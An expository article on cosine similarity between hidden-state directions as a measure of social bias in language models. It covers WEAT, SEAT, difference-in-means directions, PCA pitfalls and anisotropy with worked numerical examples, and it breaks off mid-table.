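# Cosine similarity of representation directions as a measure of social bias in language models, and its reliability across tasks

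## Hidden states, directions and social bias

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Language models convert text into vectors before they produce an answer, and since about 2016 researchers have looked for social bias in those vectors. They find a vector for a concept such as gender and another for an occupation, a trait or a group of people, then compute the angle between them. Many take a small angle as a sign that the model links the two. Whether they are right depends on what the vectors contain, which depends on how the model makes them.

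### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. At this stage, "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and information from the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state for "nurse" depends on the words that came before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

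Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore has 640 hidden states, and a researcher who wants one vector for the sentence has to choose among them or average them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how models represent a user's expertise. They averaged over all the tokens of a sentence to build their direction, but used only the last token to score a new prompt.

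### Why a concept might be a direction

None of the 4,096 entries in a hidden state is labelled "gender", but gender may still correspond to a direction in the space. This idea comes from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier systems assigned to words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If the difference between the male and female words is roughly the same for many pairs, it defines a direction, and we can measure how closely any other vector aligns with it.

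The linear representation hypothesis extends the observation to neural networks in general: they represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact form of it, in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

On this view, the hidden state after "The nurse picked up her" would contain parts representing nursing, female gender, and the grammatical need for a noun, among other things.

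Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, built a simple mathematical model of next-token prediction. They showed that in this model, the training objective and the kind of solution that gradient descent (the usual step-by-step training procedure) tends to reach together promote linear representations of concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this result covers only the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. This difference has not yet been explained.

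The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

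Results can depend on the test and on how researchers define the feature. GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black stones from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, while the same kind of readout distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy. One group of researchers tested whether a gender direction turns "king" into "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Both called the feature gender, but a direction that works for one task may not work for the other.

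Lee and colleagues also distinguish between the information a hidden state contains and the information the model uses, which matters for bias. A researcher may be able to predict gender from a hidden state even if the later layers don't use it. To show that the model uses this information, the researcher has to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

### Finding a direction by difference in means

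The commonest way to find a direction is simple subtraction. A researcher writes two sets of sentences that differ in one respect, for instance "He works at the hospital" and "She works at the hospital", and runs them all through the model. The researcher records the hidden state at the same layer and token position each time, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (average hidden state of set A) − (average hidden state of set B)

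Subtracting one set's average hidden state from the other's cancels whatever the two sets have in common. With paired sentences, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same result. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the main variants: Activation Addition uses a single pair, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many, which reduces the effect of any one sentence's quirks. Both produce a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a running model's hidden states to change its output.

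The method isolates a concept only if the contrasting sentences differ in nothing else, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) includes this condition in its account of concept directions. Real sentences seldom meet it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting sets often also differ in length, syntax, answer format or task framing, so the direction may encode those differences instead of the concept. Fuentes and Mueller contrasted sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". These differ in expertise, but also in tense and in how much time they describe. To check that the direction was relevant, they added it to the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, which made the models' answers harder to read. Subtracting it made the answers easier to read. These results show that the direction affects the complexity of answers,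 but not that it encodes only expertise.

### Cosine similarity and projection

Once a researcher has a reference direction r, there are two common ways to compare another vector a with it. That other vector can be the hidden state of a single text or a direction in its own right. Both comparisons start from the dot product a · r, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Writing ‖a‖ for the length of a:

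cosine similarity = (a · r) / (‖a‖ ‖r‖)

projection = (a · r) / ‖r‖

The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The projection is how far a extends along r, and it equals the cosine times the length of a.

Two dimensions are enough to see the difference. Let r = (1, 0), and suppose it points from male to female.

| Vector | Length | Cosine with r | Projection on r |
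|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| b = (6, 8) | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| c = (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Vectors a and b both make an angle of about 53 degrees with r, so they have the same cosine, but b extends twice as far in the female direction. Vectors a and c extend equally far, but their cosines differ because a has a large component perpendicular to r. Ranking the texts by cosine would put c first and tie a and b, while ranking them by projection would put b first.

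It matters whether a study measured a cosine or a projection, and the literature does not always distinguish them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a well-known study of how models refuse requests. The study used one difference-in-means vector in two ways. One step used the vector's length and direction, another used only its direction, and the conclusion treated the two as the same object. A cosine depends only on angle, so it stays the same if every hidden state doubles in length. A projection also needs a fixed scale, and hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, so the same projection value can be large relative to the hidden states at an early layer and small relative to those at a late one.

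Fuentes and Mueller score expertise by projection, as Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) do for gender in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. Older association tests such as WEAT use cosine similarity.

### Two senses of social bias

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) describes social bias as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups. It divides the resulting harms into representational harms, such as stereotyping and toxic language, and allocation harms, such as unequal access to opportunities. This definition concerns what a system does, but researchers also use "bias" for an association inside the model, such as a hidden state for "nurse" that leans toward female. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) calls bias in the representations "intrinsic" and bias in the outputs "extrinsic". Plainer terms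 are "representation score", for any bias score calculated from vectors inside the model, and "output bias", for a difference between social groups in the model's text or decisions.

An association is not necessarily harmful, and some tasks require a system to treat groups differently. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, give the example of systems that detect heart conditions, which need to take a patient's sex and ethnicity into account. Cyberey and colleagues likewise write that gender bias, as they define it, "may or may not lead to undesirable outcomes", depending on the context.

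A model can also make an association that does not affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background. Eight models first divided 100 probability points among high- and low-status outcomes for a person, given only the surname. Seven gave clearly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, in one case 62 points more. The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose records were identical except for the surname. The surname made practically no difference in five models. Results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for elite names.

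Across the eight models, the Pearson correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.201. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). With only eight models, this estimate is too imprecise to establish or rule out a link. The associations also came from the models' answers, so the study provides no direct evidence about hidden states. It shows that a model can produce a strong association when prompted and still treat people alike.

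Fuentes and Mueller report that a user's stated race or gender shifted the model's internal projection on the expertise direction but barely changed the reading level of its answers. The evidence for race and gender is not firm, because the differences between those groups were not significant, according to the caption of their main chart. Socioeconomic status affected both measures.

Van der Wal and colleagues argue that a model's internal associations are worth measuring even though they may not match its outputs, because one model ends up in many applications and nobody can test them all. A bias inside the model gives grounds to expect certain behaviour in a new setting, but someone still has to test whether that behaviour occurs.

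### Tests of output bias

Five kinds of output test recur in this research. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives a model a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete a text, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version than to the anti-stereotyped one; the ideal is 50%. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains multiple-choice questions about two people, covering nine social categories. Each question appears once with too little information to answer, when "unknown" is correct, and once with enough. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, in which a system decides which of two workers a "he" or "she" refers to. The test compares the system's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype with its accuracy when it does not. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga,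 Romanov and colleagues, 2019) predicts people's occupations from about 397,000 online biographies and compares how often the predictions are right for women and for men in the same occupation. The fifth test uses matched applications, which are identical except for the applicant's name. Economists used this design on human employers in 2004 by sending out fictitious résumés.

StereoSet compares probabilities, and its creators call it an intrinsic test even though it needs no access to hidden states. BBQ counts answers instead. Parrish and colleagues note that a difference in probability will not always change a model's answer, so a model can look biased on one test and fair on the other.

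Some studies label outputs as biased or unbiased and test whether a representation score separates the two groups. They usually report ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen biased output has a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a measure gives similar results when someone repeats it, and validity is whether it captures what people say it measures. In an example from van der Wal and colleagues, a ruler fixed to a wall measures a child's height more reliably than a slack measuring tape, because it gives nearly the same reading each time. If a school used the ruler to measure skill at arithmetic, the readings would be just as consistent, but they would not be valid.

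A bias score can be measured again with new sentences, a reworded prompt, or a model retrained from another random starting point. If the score changes after retraining, the cause is hard to identify, because the measure may be unreliable or the model may really have changed. Agreement between repeated measurements is not always a good sign either, since a test made of copies of a single question would be perfectly consistent, as van der Wal and colleagues observe.

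The angle between representation directions is a valid measure of bias if it agrees with output bias, and a reliable one if it stays the same when the data, prompt, task or model changes. Most of the direct evidence on validity and reliability comes from open-weight models of about 2 to 14 billion parameters, since researchers need access to the hidden states to compute the angle. Several of the studies measured projections or the effects of steering, so applying their results to cosines requires further argument.

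## How a bias score is calculated from angles

A cosine compares two vectors, but a claim about bias usually concerns dozens of words and at least two groups of people, so researchers have to choose a rule for combining many cosines into one number. They have used several rules since 2016, and two of them can give opposite results for the same vectors.

### The gender direction and direct bias

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec embeddings learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. They scaled every vector to length 1. The evidence of bias was the difference between the distance from "nurse" to "woman" and the distance from "nurse" to "man". The closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is weak evidence on its own, because all three words refer to people and "nurse" was also fairly close to "man".

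The simplest gender direction is the difference between two word vectors, such as "she" minus "he". But a single pair also reflects other uses of its words. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore calculated the difference within each of ten pairs, including "daughter" and "son" and "Mary" and "John". They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. This component explained most of the variation among the ten differences, and they used it as the gender direction g.

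Their direct bias score is the average absolute cosine between g and a list N of words that ought to be neutral:

direct bias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the score is. At c = 1 the score is the average of the absolute cosines. At c = 0 every word with any overlap with g counts as 1, which might suit an application where even a small preference is unacceptable. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the score was 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, and random vectors would not score exactly zero either. Bolukbasi and colleagues nonetheless concluded that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. The absolute value also removes the sign, so a list in which every job leans male can score the same as one in which half lean male and half lean female.

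Human ratings gave the method better support. Ten crowd workers judged each occupation for gender stereotyping, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections onto the "she" minus "he" direction. When Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projections with GloVe embeddings trained on different text, the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.81.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

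*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the implicit association test from psychology to word embeddings. In the original test, psychologists measure how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response, and treat faster sorting as a sign of association. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarities between word embeddings instead of reaction times.

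WEAT needs four sets of words. Two are targets, X and Y, such as male and female names. The other two are attributes, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size compares the two target sets:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

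A permutation test then gives a p-value. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is larger than the one between the original sets.

GloVe embeddings gave an effect size of 1.81 for career against family, with a p-value below 0.001, in a test using eight male and eight female names. The corresponding study of 38,797 people had found an effect size of 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn that WEAT's effect sizes and p-values do not have the same interpretation as those of the human test. WEAT's "subjects" are words, so the larger effect size does not show that the embeddings are more biased than the people.

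A small example shows what the effect size leaves out. Suppose the two items in X score 0.06 and 0.04, and the two in Y score −0.01 and 0.01.

| Step | Original scores | All scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of X | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Sample standard deviation of all four | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| Effect size | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Every association in the right-hand column is ten times as strong, yet the effect size is the same because it measures the separation between the two sets relative to their spread, not the size of the association. A reader therefore also needs the difference of 0.05. *Guilt by Association* (2026) still uses a difference of average cosines but doesn't divide it by a standard deviation. It reports averages of +0.073 for concepts with a female stereotype and −0.038 for those with a male stereotype.

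The result also depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample version, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of items. Dividing by the number of items instead would raise the effect size in the example from 1.61 to 1.86, and the maximum for four items from 1.73 to 2.

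A large effect size doesn't guarantee statistical significance either, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out. There are only six ways to divide four items into two labelled pairs. The actual division gives the largest difference of the six, and the formula counts only strictly larger differences, so the p-value is 0. Permutation tests commonly count the actual division as well, which gives a p-value of 1/6.

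Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, tested WEAT with only one word in each set. The effect size is then always 2 or −2, as long as the two target words differ at all in their association with the attributes. With "dog" and "cat" as targets and "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, the difference was only 0.001, but the effect size was 2.0. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" with the attributes "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "woman" and "man". Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant because the p-values were 0, but two target words can be arranged in only two ways, so a permutation test that counts the observed arrangement cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Their results are a good argument against very short word lists, though a weaker one against WEAT with eight or more words per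 set.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' objection about word frequency applies to longer lists too. In the embeddings they analysed, common words tend to have longer vectors. A neutral word can have the same dot product with "male" as with "female", but if one of the two is more common, dividing by the vector lengths makes the cosines unequal. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are roughly balanced in most text, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the cosine with the word's projection on the first principal component of the pair differences, which keeps the length of the word's vector.

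### From words to sentences

WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, which newer models do not have. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) for these models. SEAT places WEAT's words in sentences with little content of their own, such as "This is Katie" and "Jamel is here," and applies WEAT's formulas to one vector per sentence.

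The vector came from a different place in each model. For BERT, May and colleagues took the hidden state of a special token at the start of every text, and for GPT that of the last token. For ELMo they averaged over the tokens and added up the layers. A difference between two models' scores may therefore come partly from the way of extracting the vector. These are some of their effect sizes for the sentence tests:

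| Test | Averaged GloVe vectors | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European American/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues warn against taking the newer models' apparently much lower bias at face value, and the p-values they report support the warning. A test of whether men are associated with mathematics over art should give a similar result to a test of whether men are associated with science over art. BERT's p-values for the two were 0.00001 and 0.14, and GPT's were 0.89 and 0.0001. ELMo's results became more significant as the word lists shrank, although smaller lists should make an effect harder to detect.

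May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that it is absent. They suggested that the odd results may arise because the sentences carry more meaning than intended, or because cosine similarity is a poor measure of similarity between sentence vectors.

Researchers still use cosines between sentences. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) scores each sentence of a generated story by its cosine with an average male vector minus its cosine with an average female vector. The story's score is that of its most extreme sentence, so a longer story can score higher because it has more chances to contain one. The vectors come from a separate sentence encoder, so the score can also reflect the encoder's associations.

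### The angle between two directions

Difference in means allows a more compact score for the hidden states of current models. One subtraction gives a direction d from social group B to group A, and another gives the reference direction r, such as pleasant minus unpleasant texts. The score is the cosine between them:

score = cos(d, r)

A positive score means that moving from group B to group A also moves the average hidden state towards the pleasant side.

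Bolukbasi and colleagues had already used a cosine of this kind to generate analogies. They searched for pairs of words whose vectors were close together and whose difference was nearly parallel to "she" minus "he". Pairs at a small angle to this gender direction more often reflected ordinary gendered vocabulary than stereotypes. At least half of the ten judges rated 72 of the 150 pairs as appropriate, such as "sister" and "brother", and 29 as stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

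An advantage of computing d and r by subtraction is that any component shared by all the hidden states at a layer cancels out. Such a component does affect the cosine between a single hidden state and r. For single hidden states, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) instead uses projections onto the line through the two class averages.

The cosine discards the lengths of both d and r, so two models can get the same score even if the difference between the groups is a hundred times as large in one of them. Reporting the length of d and its projection on r alongside the cosine avoids this confusion.

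Researchers can also compare two bias directions with each other. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) added vectors for gender bias and racial bias, taken from layer 10 of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and subtracted a vector for refusing requests. A high cosine between the gender and race vectors would mean that the two contrasts shift the hidden states in similar directions, but not that either shift reflects hostility toward anyone.

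### Choices that change the number

Each layer gives a different d and r. *Selective Steering* (2026) computes a difference in means at each layer and rescales it to length 1. Researchers then have to pick one layer or combine several. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) runs WEAT separately on each hidden layer of BERT and reports the average effect size. Averaging can hide a strong association in a few layers, and effects of opposite sign can cancel out. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses separate validation data to choose one vector per model. Without separate data, picking the layer with the largest bias score would exaggerate the bias.

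**Token position.** *Dialz* (2025), a software toolkit for steering vectors, typically uses the hidden state of the final token. In most current models, this is the only hidden state that depends on the whole text. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) averages the final hidden states of all tokens, including those that come before any mention of the social group. If the model reads from left to right, the hidden states of these earlier tokens cannot depend on the group mentioned.

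*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) tested how much token position matters in BERT-type models by scoring 20 random sets of ten professions for gender bias in several ways. Scores from the special first token correlated only weakly with scores from the other positions, although two measures of the same bias should rank the sets in much the same order. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) found across languages that WEAT was most sensitive when it averaged over all hidden layers and over the pieces of each word. A more sensitive method finds more associations but is not necessarily more accurate.

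Delobelle and colleagues used the same professions to compare nine supposedly neutral sentence frames. When they took the representation from the special first token, many of the correlations between frames were weak and some were negative. Even "There is the …" and "The … is there", which contain the same words, had a slight negative correlation. Using the target word's hidden state gave more stable results, though attention still carries information from the surrounding words into it.

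**Difference in means or principal components.** *Dialz* uses PCA unless the user asks for a difference in means, which *Selective Steering* calls the most established method. *EasySteer* (2025), another toolkit, offers PCA in two forms. For a pair of texts with hidden states h⁺ and h⁻ and midpoint m, the inputs are:

midpoint form: h⁺ − m and h⁻ − m, for every pair

difference form: h⁺ − h⁻, for every pair

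PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of its inputs. This changes nothing in the midpoint form, where the average is already zero. In the difference form, the average is the difference in means, so subtracting it removes the vector the researcher wants. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. Difference in means recovers that vector, but PCA on the differences cannot, because they are all zero once the average is subtracted.

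For two pairs with differences (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), difference in means gives the direction (1, 0). The midpoint form of PCA gives the same direction, up to length and sign, but the difference form of PCA gives (0, 1), which is at a right angle to both. Two teams using the same model and sentences could therefore report unrelated angles, and stating only that they used PCA would not identify which direction they found.

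PCA also does not determine the sign of the direction v, since v and −v fit equally well. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative texts onto v and reverses v if the negative texts score higher. Without this step, a score could indicate bias against the wrong group. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) includes in its comparison another method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of texts and uses its weights as the direction. Some researchers weight the texts before averaging them.

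The texts used to find a reference direction determine what a small angle to it means. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* derives its gender direction from ChatGPT-written third-person descriptions with explicit gender markers. Its race direction comes from first-person sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English, so a vector can align with it because of dialect, without any mention of race. Bolukbasi and colleagues used each of their ten gender pairs to sort words that crowd workers had listed as male or female, and accuracy ranged from 75% to 93% depending on the pair.

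### Comparing scores between models and interpreting zero

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, set two requirements for a bias score. It should be comparable between models, which requires at least that its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the vectors for the attribute words. And it should be zero only when every target is equally similar to all the groups. None of the scores they analysed meets both:

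| Score | Same range in every model | Zero means no bias |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT score of one word, s | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No |
| Direct bias | Yes | No |

For the score of a single word, the proof is one line of algebra. Let â be the average of the vectors in A after scaling each to length 1, and b̂ the same for B. Then:

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The first factor is an angle, and the second is the gap between the averages of the two attribute sets, which does not depend on w and differs from model to model. For 25 pairs of gender words, Schröder and colleagues report a gap of 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa and 1.123 in BERT-large, so a word at the same angle would score more than five times as high in BERT-large. They also list 5.206 for XLNet, which must be an error or a different quantity, since two averages of unit vectors can be at most 2 apart.

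Dividing by the standard deviation removes the gap, but an effect size of 0 does not mean there is no bias. Suppose the two words in X score 0.06 and −0.06, and so do the two in Y. Each word leans towards one gender or the other, yet the effect size is 0. If all four scored 0.06, the standard deviation would be zero and the effect size undefined. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the effect size unchanged, so WEAT cannot detect whether all occupations lean male. Schröder and colleagues also found a case in DistilBERT where a smaller selection of job titles separated male from female stereotypes more clearly but had a lower effect size.

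Direct bias can be misleading because PCA may choose the wrong gender direction. Suppose two female words have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their male counterparts have (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). The sexes differ consistently only in the first number, but the second varies more, so the first principal component is (0, 1). A word at (0, 1) gets the maximum direct bias of 1 even though it is equally similar to both sexes on average, and a word at (1, 0) gets 0 even though it leans as far female as possible. Schröder and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT vectors, where two unusual gender pairs out of 25 dominated the first principal component. After they removed those two, the component represented the other pairs much better.

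Their group's alternative, set out in *The SAME score* (2022), keeps the angle and drops the gap:

SAME score of one word = cos(w, â − b̂)

The score for a list of words is the average of the absolute values of the individual word scores, and an extended version handles more than two groups. With two groups, it ranges from 0 to 1 in any model where â and b̂ differ, and it is zero only if every word is equally similar to both. It satisfies both requirements, but a score of 0.1 may not be equally serious in two models, even though the range is the same. Because the score uses absolute values, it is the same whether "nurse" leans female and "engineer" male or the other way round, so WEAT is still better for testing a particular stereotype.

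The cosine between two directions, d and r, applies the same step to the targets. If every vector has length 1 before averaging, the numerator of WEAT's effect size equals cos(d, r) multiplied by the lengths of d and r. Dividing this numerator by both lengths gives the cosine, a score from −1 to 1 in every model. A score of zero is still ambiguous because texts that lean in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages, as in WEAT.

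Much of the criticism of WEAT concerns its later use as a predictor of bias. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) recounts that WEAT began as an indicator, meant to show that embeddings reproduce the results of a psychological test, and became a predictor "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". WEAT works as a test of whether two stated sets of words differ in their associations, but a score of zero means only that the averages do not differ. Schröder and colleagues accept it for confirming that a bias exists. They also consider large differences in effect size informative. The effect size was high in DistilBERT, where male and female job titles were almost separate, and low in GPT, where they overlapped.

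Caliskan and colleagues also checked a variant of WEAT against real-world data. For 50 occupations, they measured how much more strongly each word was associated with female than with male terms, then divided this difference by the spread of the word's cosines. This score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation in US labour statistics. The gender associations of occupation words in GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88. Cosines can therefore recover a real social pattern with some precision, at least in word embeddings.

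## What an angle can show about outputs, by mathematics

The cosines in GloVe match US labour statistics, but how a model treats a borrower or job applicant depends on what it computes from the hidden state. In the simplest case it computes a dot product, and the angle between two directions then has an exact mathematical relation to the output.

### When a right angle means no effect

Suppose a model scores credit risk with a linear readout, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

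score = w · h + b

The weights form a vector w, the decision direction, and b is a constant. Let v be the direction from male to female. Moving the hidden state by λv changes the score by

λ(w · v) = λ × ‖w‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(w, v)

If w and v are perpendicular, their cosine is zero, and moving along v does not change the score. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* states that, in credit scoring, predictions determined mainly by a credit-risk direction are independent of gender only if that direction is roughly perpendicular to the gender direction.

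The last step of a language model has this linear form. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) write the probability of the next word as proportional to exp(h · u), where h is the model's final vector for the text so far and u is a fixed vector for the word. If the answer must be "Bad" or "Good", the log-odds of "Bad" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "Good") equal h · (u_Bad − u_Good). The decision direction is therefore u_Bad − u_Good.

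Difference in means fits this case well. A researcher can run the same loan applications with male and with female markers and subtract the average final vectors. The resulting direction d satisfies an exact equation:

average score for women − average score for men = w · d

The equation holds only for the vectors from which the model directly computes its answer, so it fails if the researcher averages vectors over all the tokens. It also describes averages over applicants, so opposite effects on different applicants can cancel out.

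Bias scores usually compare d with a reference direction r, such as pleasant minus unpleasant, instead of with w. This angle constrains the effect on the decision only loosely. If p = cos(d, r) and q = cos(r, w), then cos(d, w) can take any value in the range

pq ± √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

Even if r is close to the decision direction, with q = 0.9, a bias score of p = 0.3 is compatible with a cosine with the decision direction anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. If the bias score is zero, that cosine can be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.44. A bias score measured along a pleasantness direction therefore implies nothing definite about credit decisions unless that direction almost coincides with the one that determines them.

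### The length of the group difference

Suppose the researcher knows w and has scaled it to length 1. In one model, the group difference has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with w, so it moves the decision by 0.6. In another, it has length 20 and a cosine of 0.05, so it moves the decision by 1.0. The cosine is six times as large in the first model, but the effect on the decision is smaller.

If these numbers are log-odds, an applicant with an even chance of a "Bad" rating would rise to 65% in the first model and 73% in the second. An applicant already at 98.2% would rise only to 99.3% in the second model. The same dot product can change many decisions or none, depending on how close the applicants are to the threshold.

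Researchers who steer a model choose the length themselves, but vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjusted the strength of 960 directions in Qwen3-14B until each changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount, κ. For small movements, the change in a behaviour score is then approximately

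√(2κ) × (g · v) / √(vᵀFv)

Here g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest, and F is a matrix that measures how much moving in each direction changes the probabilities. The formula depends on the direction of v but not on its length.

Luo and colleagues built 320 of these directions by randomly reversing the contrasting pairs behind a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Among these 320, the rank correlation between a direction's cosine with the steering vector and its measured effect was 0.94. Cosines can thus predict effects well when the sizes are comparable. The result comes from one layer of one model, and sycophancy is not a social bias.

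### A component that all hidden states share

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The large first component that the original vectors share brings their cosine close to 1, even though their second components are opposite.

Real hidden states have such a component. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between 5,000 random pairs of hidden states. They also counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance at the layer where the languages they studied shared most.

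| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

A cosine of 0.95 between a sentence about nurses and one about women would be below average in Qwen3-8B. The table also shows two problems that are easy to confuse. In OPT-6.7B, random hidden states are nearly parallel, but the differences between them spread over thousands of dimensions, so subtracting the average hidden state should remove most of the similarity. In Qwen3-8B, the differences are concentrated in two dimensions, and subtracting the average does not change that.

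Subtracting the average also requires choosing which texts to average over. Two researchers who both "centre" their hidden states can report cosines with opposite signs if they choose different texts. If a third hidden state, (10, 4), is added to the example, the average becomes (10, 4/3). Subtracting it from the first two vectors leaves (0, −1/3) and (0, −7/3), whose cosine is +1 instead of −1.

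Differences in means such as d and r do not depend on this choice, because the average cancels out. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models that generate both text and images. The hidden states for text are clearly separated from those for images, but for many concepts, such as happy versus sad, the difference in means points in a similar direction in both media. The closer the two directions are, the better a vector from one medium steers generation in the other.

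### The choice of coordinates

Let the group direction be d = (1, 1) and the reference direction be r = (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we triple the first coordinate of every hidden state, a readout that divides this coordinate by three gives the same output as before.

| | Original coordinates | First coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Group direction d | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Reference direction r | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
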